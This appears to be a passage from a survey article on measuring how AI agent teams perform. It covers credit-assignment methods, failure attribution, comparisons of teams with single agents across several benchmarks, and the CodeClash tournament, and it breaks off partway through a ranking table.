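Removal is still the better measure for deciding whether to keep a member. In the example, dropping the reviewer would lower the team's score by 20 points, even though its Shapley value is 10. Kim and colleagues used removal this way when they tested TeamBench without its verifier.

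But assigning credit by removal can mislead when two members do the same job. Suppose the team gains a second reviewer that catches exactly the same faults as the first, so the team's score stays at 50%. Removing either reviewer changes nothing, so each gets no credit, but removing both would lower the score by 20 points. The Shapley value gives each reviewer 3.3 points and the implementer 43.3.

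#### The cost of trying every group

To calculate exact Shapley values, the examiner needs a score for every possible group of members. A team of n members has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups, while removing one member at a time requires only n + 1 scores.

| Members | Scores for removal | Scores for Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,575 |

Each of these scores is a success rate, which takes many runs to measure. With 100 runs per group, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. At that number of runs per group, a five-member team would need 3,100 runs to calculate Shapley values and 600 to measure the effect of removing each member in turn. Averaging over a random sample of joining orders takes fewer runs but makes the result less precise.

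When roles are fixed, an agent's credit can depend on the benchmark's rules rather than on its work, and more runs cannot fix this. In SWE-Team-Bench's four-agent scenarios, each agent has a required action that no other can perform, so no smaller group can complete the workflow. However well an agent works, it therefore gets exactly a quarter of the credit for the workflow under the Shapley value, and all of it if credit is measured by removing that agent. The examiner could instead replace an agent with a standard one in the same role, but the credit would then depend on which standard agent the examiner chose.

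Developers can also use these methods to train teams. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a training method that rewards each agent partly for its estimated marginal contribution, based on the Shapley value. The paper reports an average improvement of 14% over other multi-agent approaches. SHARP also rewards accuracy and tool use, so this figure does not show how much of the gain came from dividing credit.

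### AgentWorld: tracing which actions helped

An examiner can also trace contributions within a single run, without rerunning the team with members missing. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentWorld* with teams of 3 to 20 agents in a role-playing game. People wrote 100 tasks, and a model generated 100 variants of them. The agents have different skills, equipment and starting places, and can coordinate only by chat. Each agent takes one action per round, and a task allows 25 to 55 rounds.

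In the first task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff. The lumberjack can cut logs, the woodworker can turn them into sticks, and the wizard can combine the sticks with a bead it already has. A program checks whether anyone has a staff at the end, which shows whether the team succeeded but not whether the agents worked together efficiently.

Shu and colleagues' second measure, Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE), is the share of actions that helped to produce the result:

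CCE = number of contributing actions / total number of actions

A model judge marks the action that achieved the goal, then works backwards through the rounds, marking each action that enabled one already marked. A failed task has a CCE of zero.

The table shows an invented run of a simplified version of the staff task, with the contributing actions in bold. In each round, the lumberjack acts first, then the woodworker, then the wizard.

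| Round | Lumberjack | Woodworker | Wizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Cuts logs** | **Asks for logs** | Looks for beads |
| 2 | **Gives logs to woodworker** | Waits | Offers help |
| 3 | Cuts more logs | **Makes sticks** | Waits |
| 4 | Cuts more logs | **Gives sticks to wizard** | **Makes staff** |

The wizard needed the sticks from the woodworker, who needed the logs from the lumberjack. The graph has one main chain and one branch:

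- cuts logs → gives logs → makes sticks → gives sticks → makes staff
- asks for logs → gives logs

Six of the 12 actions contributed, so the CCE is 0.5. The same calculation for each agent gives 2/4 for the lumberjack, 3/4 for the woodworker and 1/4 for the wizard. In Shu and colleagues' example from a real run, 12 of 27 actions contributed, for a CCE of 0.44.

The wizard's low figure does not mean that it was a bad teammate, because it had nothing useful to do until the sticks arrived and the game requires every agent to act in every round. Even the fastest possible run of this example would take three rounds, and only five of its nine actions (56%) would be necessary. CCE therefore depends on both how well the agents cooperate and how much of the task they can do at the same time.

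#### What the AgentWorld scores show

Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four main models, completed 52.0% of the human-written tasks. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest agents can do now.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average partial score | CCE, all tasks | CCE, completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 71.5% | 0.320 | 0.609 |
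| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 62.7% | 0.294 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 62.6% | 0.206 | 0.571 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 43.5% | 0.125 | 0.625 |

Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of even the best model's actions contributed to success, but only because they count every action in a failed task as wasted. In completed tasks, more than half of every model's actions contributed. By this measure, DeepSeek R1-70B, whose figure can be derived from the other columns, did slightly better than Gemini 3 Flash. The average over all tasks therefore mostly reflects the success rate, and the figure for completed tasks is a better measure of how efficiently the agents worked.

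To check the judge, a person independently labelled 84 actions and agreed with it on 69 (kappa 0.64). Two other judge models gave somewhat different CCE scores but ranked the four models in the same order. The judge has instructions to include actions that helped only a little, which raises the scores.

Sending more messages did not make a team more successful. GPT-5 Mini's teams sent 44 messages per task on average, and Gemini 3 Flash's sent 11. Many of the faulty messages were out of date. For example, one agent asked whether the sticks were ready after the wizard had already made the staff.

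Still, switching off chat hurt performance. Without it, Gemini 3 Flash completed 22.9% of tasks, and 17.6% when the agents were also given a human-written plan. Without chat, the agents could not repair the plan when something went wrong. These percentages are consistent with a set of about 35 tasks, and ordinary teams completed 54.3% of the tasks in a set that size. In CooperBench, by contrast, messages made almost no difference to the final score. AgentWorld's agents have to hand materials to one another, so they may have more to gain from saying what they need and where they are.

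### Kinds of failure

Neither a success rate nor a share of useful actions explains what went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a list of failures by reading the records of 150 runs. Human annotators who applied the list agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88). A model judge then labelled more than 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent systems. The list has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

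| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores its role, repeats a step or does not know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or does not ask for clarification |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | The team stops too early, or checks the result badly or not at all |

Many of the failures in the first group could also happen to an agent working alone, so they are not necessarily failures of teamwork.

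A team's organisation can affect its success even when the model stays the same. Two design changes to ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company, raised its success rate by 9.4% and 15.6%. The failure shares in the table come from particular systems running models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and newer teams may fail in different proportions. Counting failures also does not show which ones caused a bad result, since a run can contain several mistakes and recover from some of them.

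### Finding the agent responsible

The agent that delivers a wrong answer is often not the one that caused it. *CoLFA* (2026) examined failed runs in which one agent's decision was the critical mistake. In 65.3% of these cases in LongRCA, a collection of 1,032 multi-agent runs, a different agent produced the final output.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned a failure into a success. If there are several, the earliest one counts. The paper's Who&When collection has 184 failure records from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

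The best methods that Zhang and colleagues tested named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Later results are better, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison:

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, short records | 66.7% | 50.8% |
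| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, long records | 82.1% | 35.7% |

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the Opus 5 results, which use records from Who&When. The short records average 9 steps and the long ones 29, so guessing the exact step would be much harder in the long ones. The percentages are consistent only with samples of 63 short and 28 long records, so one more correct answer on a long record would raise the long-record score by 3.6 points. Even the best of these models would often point a developer to the wrong step.

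Errors seem harder to locate in team runs than in single-agent runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excluded single-agent runs from its test because existing methods already located nearly all the errors in them.

Failures are easier to diagnose with more complete records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures, recording everything each agent received as well as what it wrote. Without the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy in identifying the agent at fault dropped from 66% to 54%, and accuracy in identifying the step dropped from 30% to 17%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step to test the diagnosis raised step accuracy to 33.3%, a small gain for the extra computation.

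Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead traced how information passed from step to step before deciding what caused the failure. This improved on the previous best step accuracy by 3.45 percentage points on Who&When's long records and 4.40 on its short ones. Their method asks a model whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed, but does not rerun the system to check.

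#### Who should get the blame

Suppose the implementer in the Astropy scenario writes a faulty patch and the reviewer approves it. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the implementer is responsible, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer, because the team could still have recovered until the reviewer approved the patch. A method could therefore diagnose the run perfectly and still be marked wrong on one of the two benchmarks.

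Both rules also assign the fault to one agent, even when two may share it. This simplifies scoring, but a developer might need to improve both the implementer and the reviewer. People also don't always agree, even when they have a rule to follow. Chen and colleagues' annotators had an initial agreement of 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect, so some of the errors attributed to automatic methods may be reasonable differences of opinion.

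*Aegis* (2025) avoids much of this uncertainty by inserting mistakes into successful runs, so the researchers know where each failure began. This produces many labelled examples without weeks of human work. But an inserted mistake may be easier to spot than one an agent makes itself and then defends to the rest of the team.

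## Does a team do better than one agent?

A developer needs a single-agent baseline to tell whether a team was worth assembling, even after working out which members contributed to its score. Results so far are mixed. Pairs in CooperBench usually did worse than one agent, while some of TeamBench's teams did better. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) that earlier studies often gave teams and single agents different instructions, tools or amounts of computing. A team that wins under such conditions may owe its lead to extra computing.

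### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison uses the same model, tools, grader and budget for the team and the single agent. Researchers can set the budget in tokens, money or elapsed time. Five agents working in parallel for an hour take the same elapsed time as one agent working for an hour, but they use roughly five times the tokens. Equal numbers of tokens can also cost different amounts, because AI companies charge less for text that a model has recently processed (cached input) than for new text.

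Whether a team does better than one agent can depend on the budget and the deadline. In Vals AI's tests, a single agent running GPT 6 Sol at medium effort (a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts) built web applications for $1.22 each and scored 77.6%. A team at the same effort scored 84.9% for $3.07, and a single agent at maximum effort scored 89% for $4.82. With $5 per application and no deadline, the single agent at maximum effort would be the best of the three. But it typically took 38 minutes and the team took 12, so a 15-minute deadline would favour the team. A $2 budget would cover only the single agent at medium effort.

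The budget also has to cover the whole team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on web-application tasks and found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as the team grew. For example, if one agent used 100,000 tokens and each of eight agents used 60,000, tokens per agent would fall by 40% while the total would rise to 480,000. Tokens per agent also don't measure the quality of the applications, so the result doesn't show that eight is the best team size overall.

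The money spent on a team could instead pay for one agent to reason for longer, or for several separate attempts with only the best one kept. A team that beats an ordinary single agent may still do worse than either alternative.

### Four kinds of team on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of these five arrangements. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All arrangements had the same tools and task instructions.

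In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results. A decentralised team has no lead, and its members debate in rounds until they agree. A hybrid team has a lead, but the other agents can also message one another directly.

The table gives the average single-agent score on each benchmark, and the best and worst reported team results as percentage changes from that score.

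| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Junior analyst's tasks | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
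| SWE-bench Verified | Program repairs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The largest gain was 28 percentage points (from 34.9% to 63.1%), and the largest loss was 40 (from 56.8% to 17.0%). The average change across all the teams was −0.3%, but almost no team's change was close to that average.

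The records of individual runs suggest why the extremes differ so much. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news and regulations while a second searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. None had to wait for the others, and the lead agent combined their findings at the end.

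The independent teams did badly on most benchmarks, but this is not evidence against running several agents separately, because the teams didn't pick the best answer or take a vote. A wrong answer from one agent therefore became part of the joint result.

#### Overhead and errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues measure overhead as the percentage of extra turns a team takes compared with a single agent. They also use the records to estimate how far errors spread through a team, with the single agent set at 1. The success rates below match the averages for the four benchmarks other than SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

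| Arrangement | Success | Turns | Overhead | Error spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

The error spread of 17.2 is an estimate of the extra work that errors cause during a run, not a ratio of wrong answers. The independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and the single agents 53.4%, a ratio of only 1.18. The error spread did not help to predict success once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for the other measures.

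The paper describes the computing as matched, but this is doubtful. Every arrangement had the same limit on total steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than a single agent would. The paper also gives an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for all arrangements. Yet it reports that centralised teams had less than a third as many successes per token as single agents, with almost the same success rate, which is possible only if the teams used more tokens. If so, the teams' losses on PlanCraft are more striking because they came despite the extra computing, which may also explain part of the gain on Finance Agent.

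#### The 45% threshold

Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts a configuration's score from 19 quantities, including the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the measures of coordination. They tested it with five-fold cross-validation, each time fitting it to four fifths of the configurations and predicting the scores of the rest. The model explained about 37% of the variation in the held-out scores (R² = 0.373).

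A much simpler version used only general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, and had an R² of 0.360. Overhead, messages and error spread therefore added almost nothing. This is partly because each measure has one value per arrangement, used on every benchmark, so it carries little more information than the arrangement's name.

The model is better at choosing between arrangements. It identified the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing. But it was fitted to other results from the same benchmarks, so this doesn't show that it could choose well for a new kind of task.

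The best-known result of the study is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The figure comes from two of the model's coefficients. The predicted effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single-agent score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The expression is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, more agents raise the predicted score, and above it they lower it.

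The exact threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so with the second coefficient unchanged, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The second coefficient was also no longer statistically significant when Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The single-agent score remained a significant predictor, but this mainly reflects that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

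Decentralised teams gained on WorkBench despite a high baseline of 62.9%, and centralised teams lost on Terminal-Bench despite a low one of 34.4%. The overall pattern still matches TeamBench, which found the largest benefits on the hardest tasks and with the weakest models. As in TeamBench, unlucky single-agent runs may explain part of the pattern, particularly on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks.

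### Fifty web applications

Vals AI's comparison, from October 2026, used newer models and larger tasks. GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications as a single agent and as a team, at medium and maximum effort. The score is the average share of interface tests that each application passed. Each pair of costs and times below lists the single agent first.

| Model and effort | One agent | Team | Difference in points (95% interval) | Cost per application | Median time in minutes |
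|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22, $3.07 | 12.4, 11.9 |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82, $8.54 | 38.4, 27.6 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08, $9.10 | 20.3, 26.6 |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77, $122 | 74.7, 174.1 |

Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. Most of the extra money went on cached input, because the model has to reread a separate copy of the specification and a separate history for each agent. In Opus's maximum-effort teams, the subordinate agents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application and the lead read 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

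Working in parallel saved time for Sol, whose lead agent divided the application among other agents within the first few minutes. Opus's lead usually began by writing an agreement on how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves. This is a sensible way to prevent the mismatches seen in CooperBench, but each wave had to wait for the previous one, and Opus's teams took longer than single agents.

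For Sol at medium effort, the team scored 7.3 points more than the single agent, at about 25 cents per extra point. Raising the single agent's effort to the maximum added 11.4 points at about 32 cents each, a larger gain at a similar price per point. For Opus at maximum effort, the team's extra 3.4 points cost about $29 each, and that gain may not be real. Changing the model could be cheaper than adding agents or raising effort. One Opus agent at medium effort scored about as well as Sol's most expensive team for less than half the price.

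#### Telling a gain from noise

Some applications are much harder than others, and this variation can hide a real difference between two setups. Suppose a single agent scores 30, 60 and 90 on three applications and a team scores 36, 68 and 97. The team does better on every application, by a similar amount each time (6, 8 and 7 points), but the averages, 60 and 67, look hard to tell apart because each set of scores spans about 60 points.

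A paired t-test uses the differences. It divides their average by its standard error:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

where n is the number of applications. In the invented example, the standard error is about 0.6 points. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give about 25 points, and the gain would be undetectable.

For Sol at medium effort, the published interval implies a standard error of about 2.5 points and a t-statistic of about 2.9. The p-value is 0.005, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if teams and single agents were equally good on average. Vals AI ran four such tests. If teams made no difference in any of them and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value below the usual limit of 0.05. A common correction divides that limit by the number of tests, giving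 0.0125, and Sol's p-value is below that too.

The differences still had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If they followed a bell curve, the team did worse than the single agent on about a third of the applications. Each setup ran only once per application, so nobody can tell whether a team was unsuited to those applications or just unlucky. The interval for the average accounts for this kind of luck, but not for anything that affected a whole setup at once, such as a technical fault on the day of the runs.

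Teams may still have made a difference in the other three results. The interval for Opus at maximum effort includes a gain of 8.3 points as well as a loss of 1.4. More runs would narrow it, but at $122 per application, another 50 team runs would cost about $6,100.

Sol's significant gain was over a single-agent score of 77.6%, so it is a counterexample to the 45% threshold as a general rule. It does not show that a team would win on an equal budget, because the team spent 2.5 times as much as the single agent. The two percentages also measure different things. Sol's score is the share of tests passed, and an agent could pass 77.6% of them without completing any application, whereas Kim, Gu and colleagues mostly counted completed tasks. In the other three comparisons, the single agent scored 89% or higher and the team showed no clear gain, which fits the weaker claim that teams add less as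 single agents get better.

### Talking or trying separately

A team of four should do better than four agents that never communicate, or the communication has achieved nothing. Best of k is the best result from k separate attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single agent succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 19%, and for 16 attempts it is 56%. A team of four therefore has to beat 19% to do better than four separate agents, and if it reached 56% it would match 16 separate agents.

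The formula applies to one task at a time. If an agent solves one game 10% of the time and another never, its average is still 5%, but with 16 attempts at each game, its average chance of at least one success is 41%. Best of k also assumes that somebody can recognise a success. This is easy when a game shows that the player has won, but harder for a program without a complete test.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, compared teams against separate attempts on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to work out the rules. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. The teams had no lead or assigned roles. Their members shared files in which they announced what they were trying and recorded what they found. Each member had to start with a different approach and could adopt a teammate's only after seeing a clearly better result.

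Single agents made 64 attempts at each game, and teams of three and teams of five each made 20. In FT09, six of the 64 single-agent attempts succeeded. Three of those 64 attempts chosen at random would include at least one success 25.9% of the time, but teams of three solved the game 90% of the time. In LP85, no single agent succeeded, while teams of five solved the game 65% of the time.

| Team size | Team | Best of the same number | Separate agents needed to match the team |
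|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

The percentages are averages over all 25 games. Park and colleagues summarise the result as a team matching about four times as many separate agents, although the actual ratios were 4.3 and 6.6.

The ratios are much less certain than the finding that communication helped. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games, and half of their 8.0% came from FT09. In two of those four games, the published rates imply that exactly one of the 64 single agents succeeded. One more success in either game would have lowered the number of separate agents needed from 33 to 26, and one fewer would have raised it to 64. The claim that the advantage grows with team size is also tentative, because it rests on only two team sizes and so few solved games.

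Communicating teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of separate agents. But matching a team's result with more separate agents took 3.8 times as many tokens as the team of three used, and 4.9 times as many as the team of five used.

Park and colleagues also compared teams with a single agent on equal budgets in two games, SB26 and LP85, by giving the single agent five times the usual number of actions. In SB26, teams of five reached the end in 15% of runs, while the single agent never did. In LP85, the single agent's success rate was at most 10% on every level. Communication had already helped in both games, so the test favoured teams.

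#### How one agent's idea helped another

In another of Park and colleagues' tasks, agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 three-agent teams filled 94.5% of the space on average, compared with 88.3% for the best of 60 single agents. The two groups had the same total working time. In the winning team, one agent sent a message suggesting that each piece be placed where it touched the most occupied squares, but its version was slow. A second agent read the message and wrote a faster version without looking at the first agent's code. A third improved the rule by also counting contact with the rectangle's sides.

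In a third task, agents had 96 hours to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping it at least 99.4% accurate. Four communicating agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reached 1,957 bytes. The best of four separate agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the smallest known human version was 2,461 bytes. The comparisons in both tasks use the best runs, so they are better evidence of what communication made possible than of how often it would help.

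A simple model explains the advantage. Suppose a task has two stages. Agent A would need one hour for the first and five for the second, and agent B would need four and two. Working separately, each takes six hours. If they share each result as soon as one of them has it, the first stage takes one hour and the second takes two, for a total of three. In general, separate agents finish in the shortest of their total times, while a team finishes in the sum of the shortest times for each stage:

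separate: minimum over agents of (sum over stages of X)

team: sum over stages of (minimum over agents of X)

Here X is the time an agent needs for a stage. The second quantity is never larger than the first. But the model assumes that passing on a result takes no time, that the agents can tell a good result from a bad one, and that they keep trying different things afterwards.

#### When communication did not help

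The first assumption fails when compute is limited. Separate agents outperformed teams in ARC-AGI-3 until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens, and in the digit task for roughly the first hour. When five agents shared the number of actions normally given to one, they did worse than a single agent in both SB26 and LP85.

Recognising a good result is harder without a reliable score to check while working. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks and runs its official tests only after the agent has finished. Single agents solved 52.5% of the tasks, teams of two solved 60.7%, and the better of two agents working separately solved 62.4%. The last two figures differ by less than two tasks, so they don't show that communication did harm.

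Best of two also has an advantage that a user would lack, because it used the official tests to choose the better of two finished attempts, while the team had to submit one. A user who chose between two attempts at random would expect to succeed 52.5% of the time, and would do better with the team.

Agents can also fail to use what they are told. In a test from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

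### Large teams that built one program

AI companies have also published accounts of much larger teams. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on gcc for a few steps, and the programs it produces run more slowly than those gcc produces with all optimisation switched off.

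The agents worked well in parallel while there were many separate failing tests, because each could take a different one. Compiling Linux was a single large job, so they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having gcc compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler only the rest, so that each agent hit different bugs. The team's success therefore depended on a person finding a way to divide the work.

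Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project, which allows a comparison between models, but he reports no run in which a single Opus 4.6 agent had the whole budget. Working at the same speed, one agent would need 32 weeks to match sixteen agents working for two weeks.

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Lin, describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used hundreds of agents to write a web browser of more than a million lines in about a week. In an earlier arrangement, agents with equal roles claimed tasks in a shared file that only one could change at a time. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor solved most of these problems by separating planners, which create tasks, from workers, which carry them out. Lin says a single agent is slow on complex projects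 but gives no measurements of its performance.

The browser "fell far short of polished software", according to Lin's later *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Cursor then had an old and a new version of its system rebuild the database program SQLite in the language Rust, using only SQLite's documentation. The Decoder reports that after four hours the new version scored 73% to 85% and the old one 11% to 77%. In runs with the model Grok 4.5, the old system recorded 68,000 sets of changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one, and had more than 70,000 merge conflicts. The amount of activity was clearly not a good measure of progress. These scores compare two ways of organising a large team, so they don't show whether a team does better than one agent.

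Anthropic compared a team with separate agents in a search for security flaws. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and 15 open-source programs to examine, and they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but the separate agents were told to search only the core of each program, and about half of the team's finds were elsewhere. Within the core, Anthropic judged the number of tokens used per flaw to be comparable. Both groups found only 12 of the same flaws, so the team was useful partly because it looked in different places.

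In a second experiment, Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The games were poor whether the agents organised themselves, had set roles or worked under a chief executive. Teams of 80 running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed nearly a thousand changes each and merged few of them. Teams running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because the agents kept to their own files. Anthropic reports no game built by a single agent for comparison.

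A baseline for such projects is expensive to run. Programmers used parallel agents to translate Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, into Rust. Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at standard prices. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and that he used an unreleased Claude model for much of the work.

The nearest thing to a single-agent baseline for Cursor's browser came from an outsider. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how this person, guiding one Codex agent throughout, produced a 20,000-line browser in three days that successfully displayed Willison's own website. Cursor's browser had about 80 times as many lines, but nobody ran the two through the same tests, so we can't say how much better it was.

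## How does CodeClash work, and what did it find?

In CodeClash, agents keep revising programs that play against each other. The contests measure how well an agent can improve software when nobody tells it what to change.

### One tournament

In one tournament run by Yang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 competed against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at BattleSnake, a game in which snakes try to outlast each other on a grid. Both models started with the same folder, which held the rules, the software that runs the game, and a simple, working snake program.

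Each round begins with an edit phase, in which the models work separately. They use mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold whose only tool is a command line. On each turn the model explains its reasoning, issues one command and sees the output. It can take up to 30 turns and spend up to $1, and it can stop early. The spending limit almost never mattered, but some models often used all their turns. The instructions describe the game in a few sentences and suggest general ideas, such as writing tools to analyse past games, but give no advice on how to play.

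The two programs then compete, usually 1,000 times, because chance affects most of the games. In most of the arenas, the program that wins more games wins the round, so a result of 501 to 499 counts the same as 1,000 to 0. If only one program runs without errors, it wins automatically. The software then copies the game logs into both models' folders, and the next round begins. After 15 rounds, the model that has won more rounds wins the tournament. If they are tied, the model that won a round most recently wins.

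A model starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. It has only its folder, which contains its program, a record of its past edits, the game logs, and any notes or scripts it saved. It cannot see its opponent's code, so it has to work out the opponent's strategy from the logs.

### The six games

Each game has its own arena, which is software that runs the programs against each other and determines a winner. All six games existed before CodeClash, most of them as programming contests for people.

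| Arena | What the program controls | How it wins | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | A snake on a grid | Outlasts the other snake | Python |
| Core War | A set of instructions in shared memory | Makes the opponent's instructions fail | Redcode |
| Halite | Pieces that spread across a map | Holds the most territory | C, C++, OCaml or Rust |
| Poker | A player at no-limit Texas Hold'em | Wins the most chips | Python |
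| RoboCode | A tank | Scores the most for survival and damage | Java |
| RobotRumble | A growing team of robots | Has more robots after 100 turns | JavaScript |

The BattleSnake board is 11 by 11 squares. Each snake starts three squares long with 100 health points. It loses one point per turn and regains health by eating food, which also makes it one square longer. It dies if it hits a wall, its own body or the other snake's body. If two heads collide, the longer snake survives, but if the snakes are the same length, both die.

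The model's program must contain a function called `move`. On every turn, the game gives this function the full state of the board, and the function has to return a direction. A simple version could look like this:

```python
def move(game_state):
    safe = [d for d in ("up", "down", "left", "right")
            if not hits_something(game_state, d)]
    best = max(safe, key=lambda d: free_space(game_state, d),
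               default="up")
    return {"move": best}
```

The function first lists the directions that don't lead straight into an obstacle, then picks the one with the most open space. The model would also have to write `hits_something` and `free_space`. `free_space` might count the squares the snake could reach after the move, so that a snake of length twelve doesn't turn into a pocket of seven squares. Better programs also simulate several turns ahead, or attack only when their snake is longer.

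The log of each game records the position, length and health of both snakes on every turn. A thousand such logs are too long to read through, so a model has to write a script to find out why it is losing. The script could count, for example, how many games the model's snake lost by starving, by hitting a wall and by losing a head-on collision.

### The ranking

Yang and colleagues tested eight models from 2025. Each of the 28 pairs of models played ten tournaments in each of six arenas, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. A tournament took 75 minutes on average.

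The table gives the models' Elo ratings, which are fitted to their wins and losses. The larger the gap between two models' ratings, the more likely the higher-rated model is to win. The overall ratings imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would beat GPT-5 in about 54% of tournaments and Qwen3-Coder in about 93%.

| Model | Overall | BattleSnake | Core War | Halite | Poker | RoboCode | RobotRumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
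| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1470 | 1641 | 1408 | 1248 | 1361 | 1423 |
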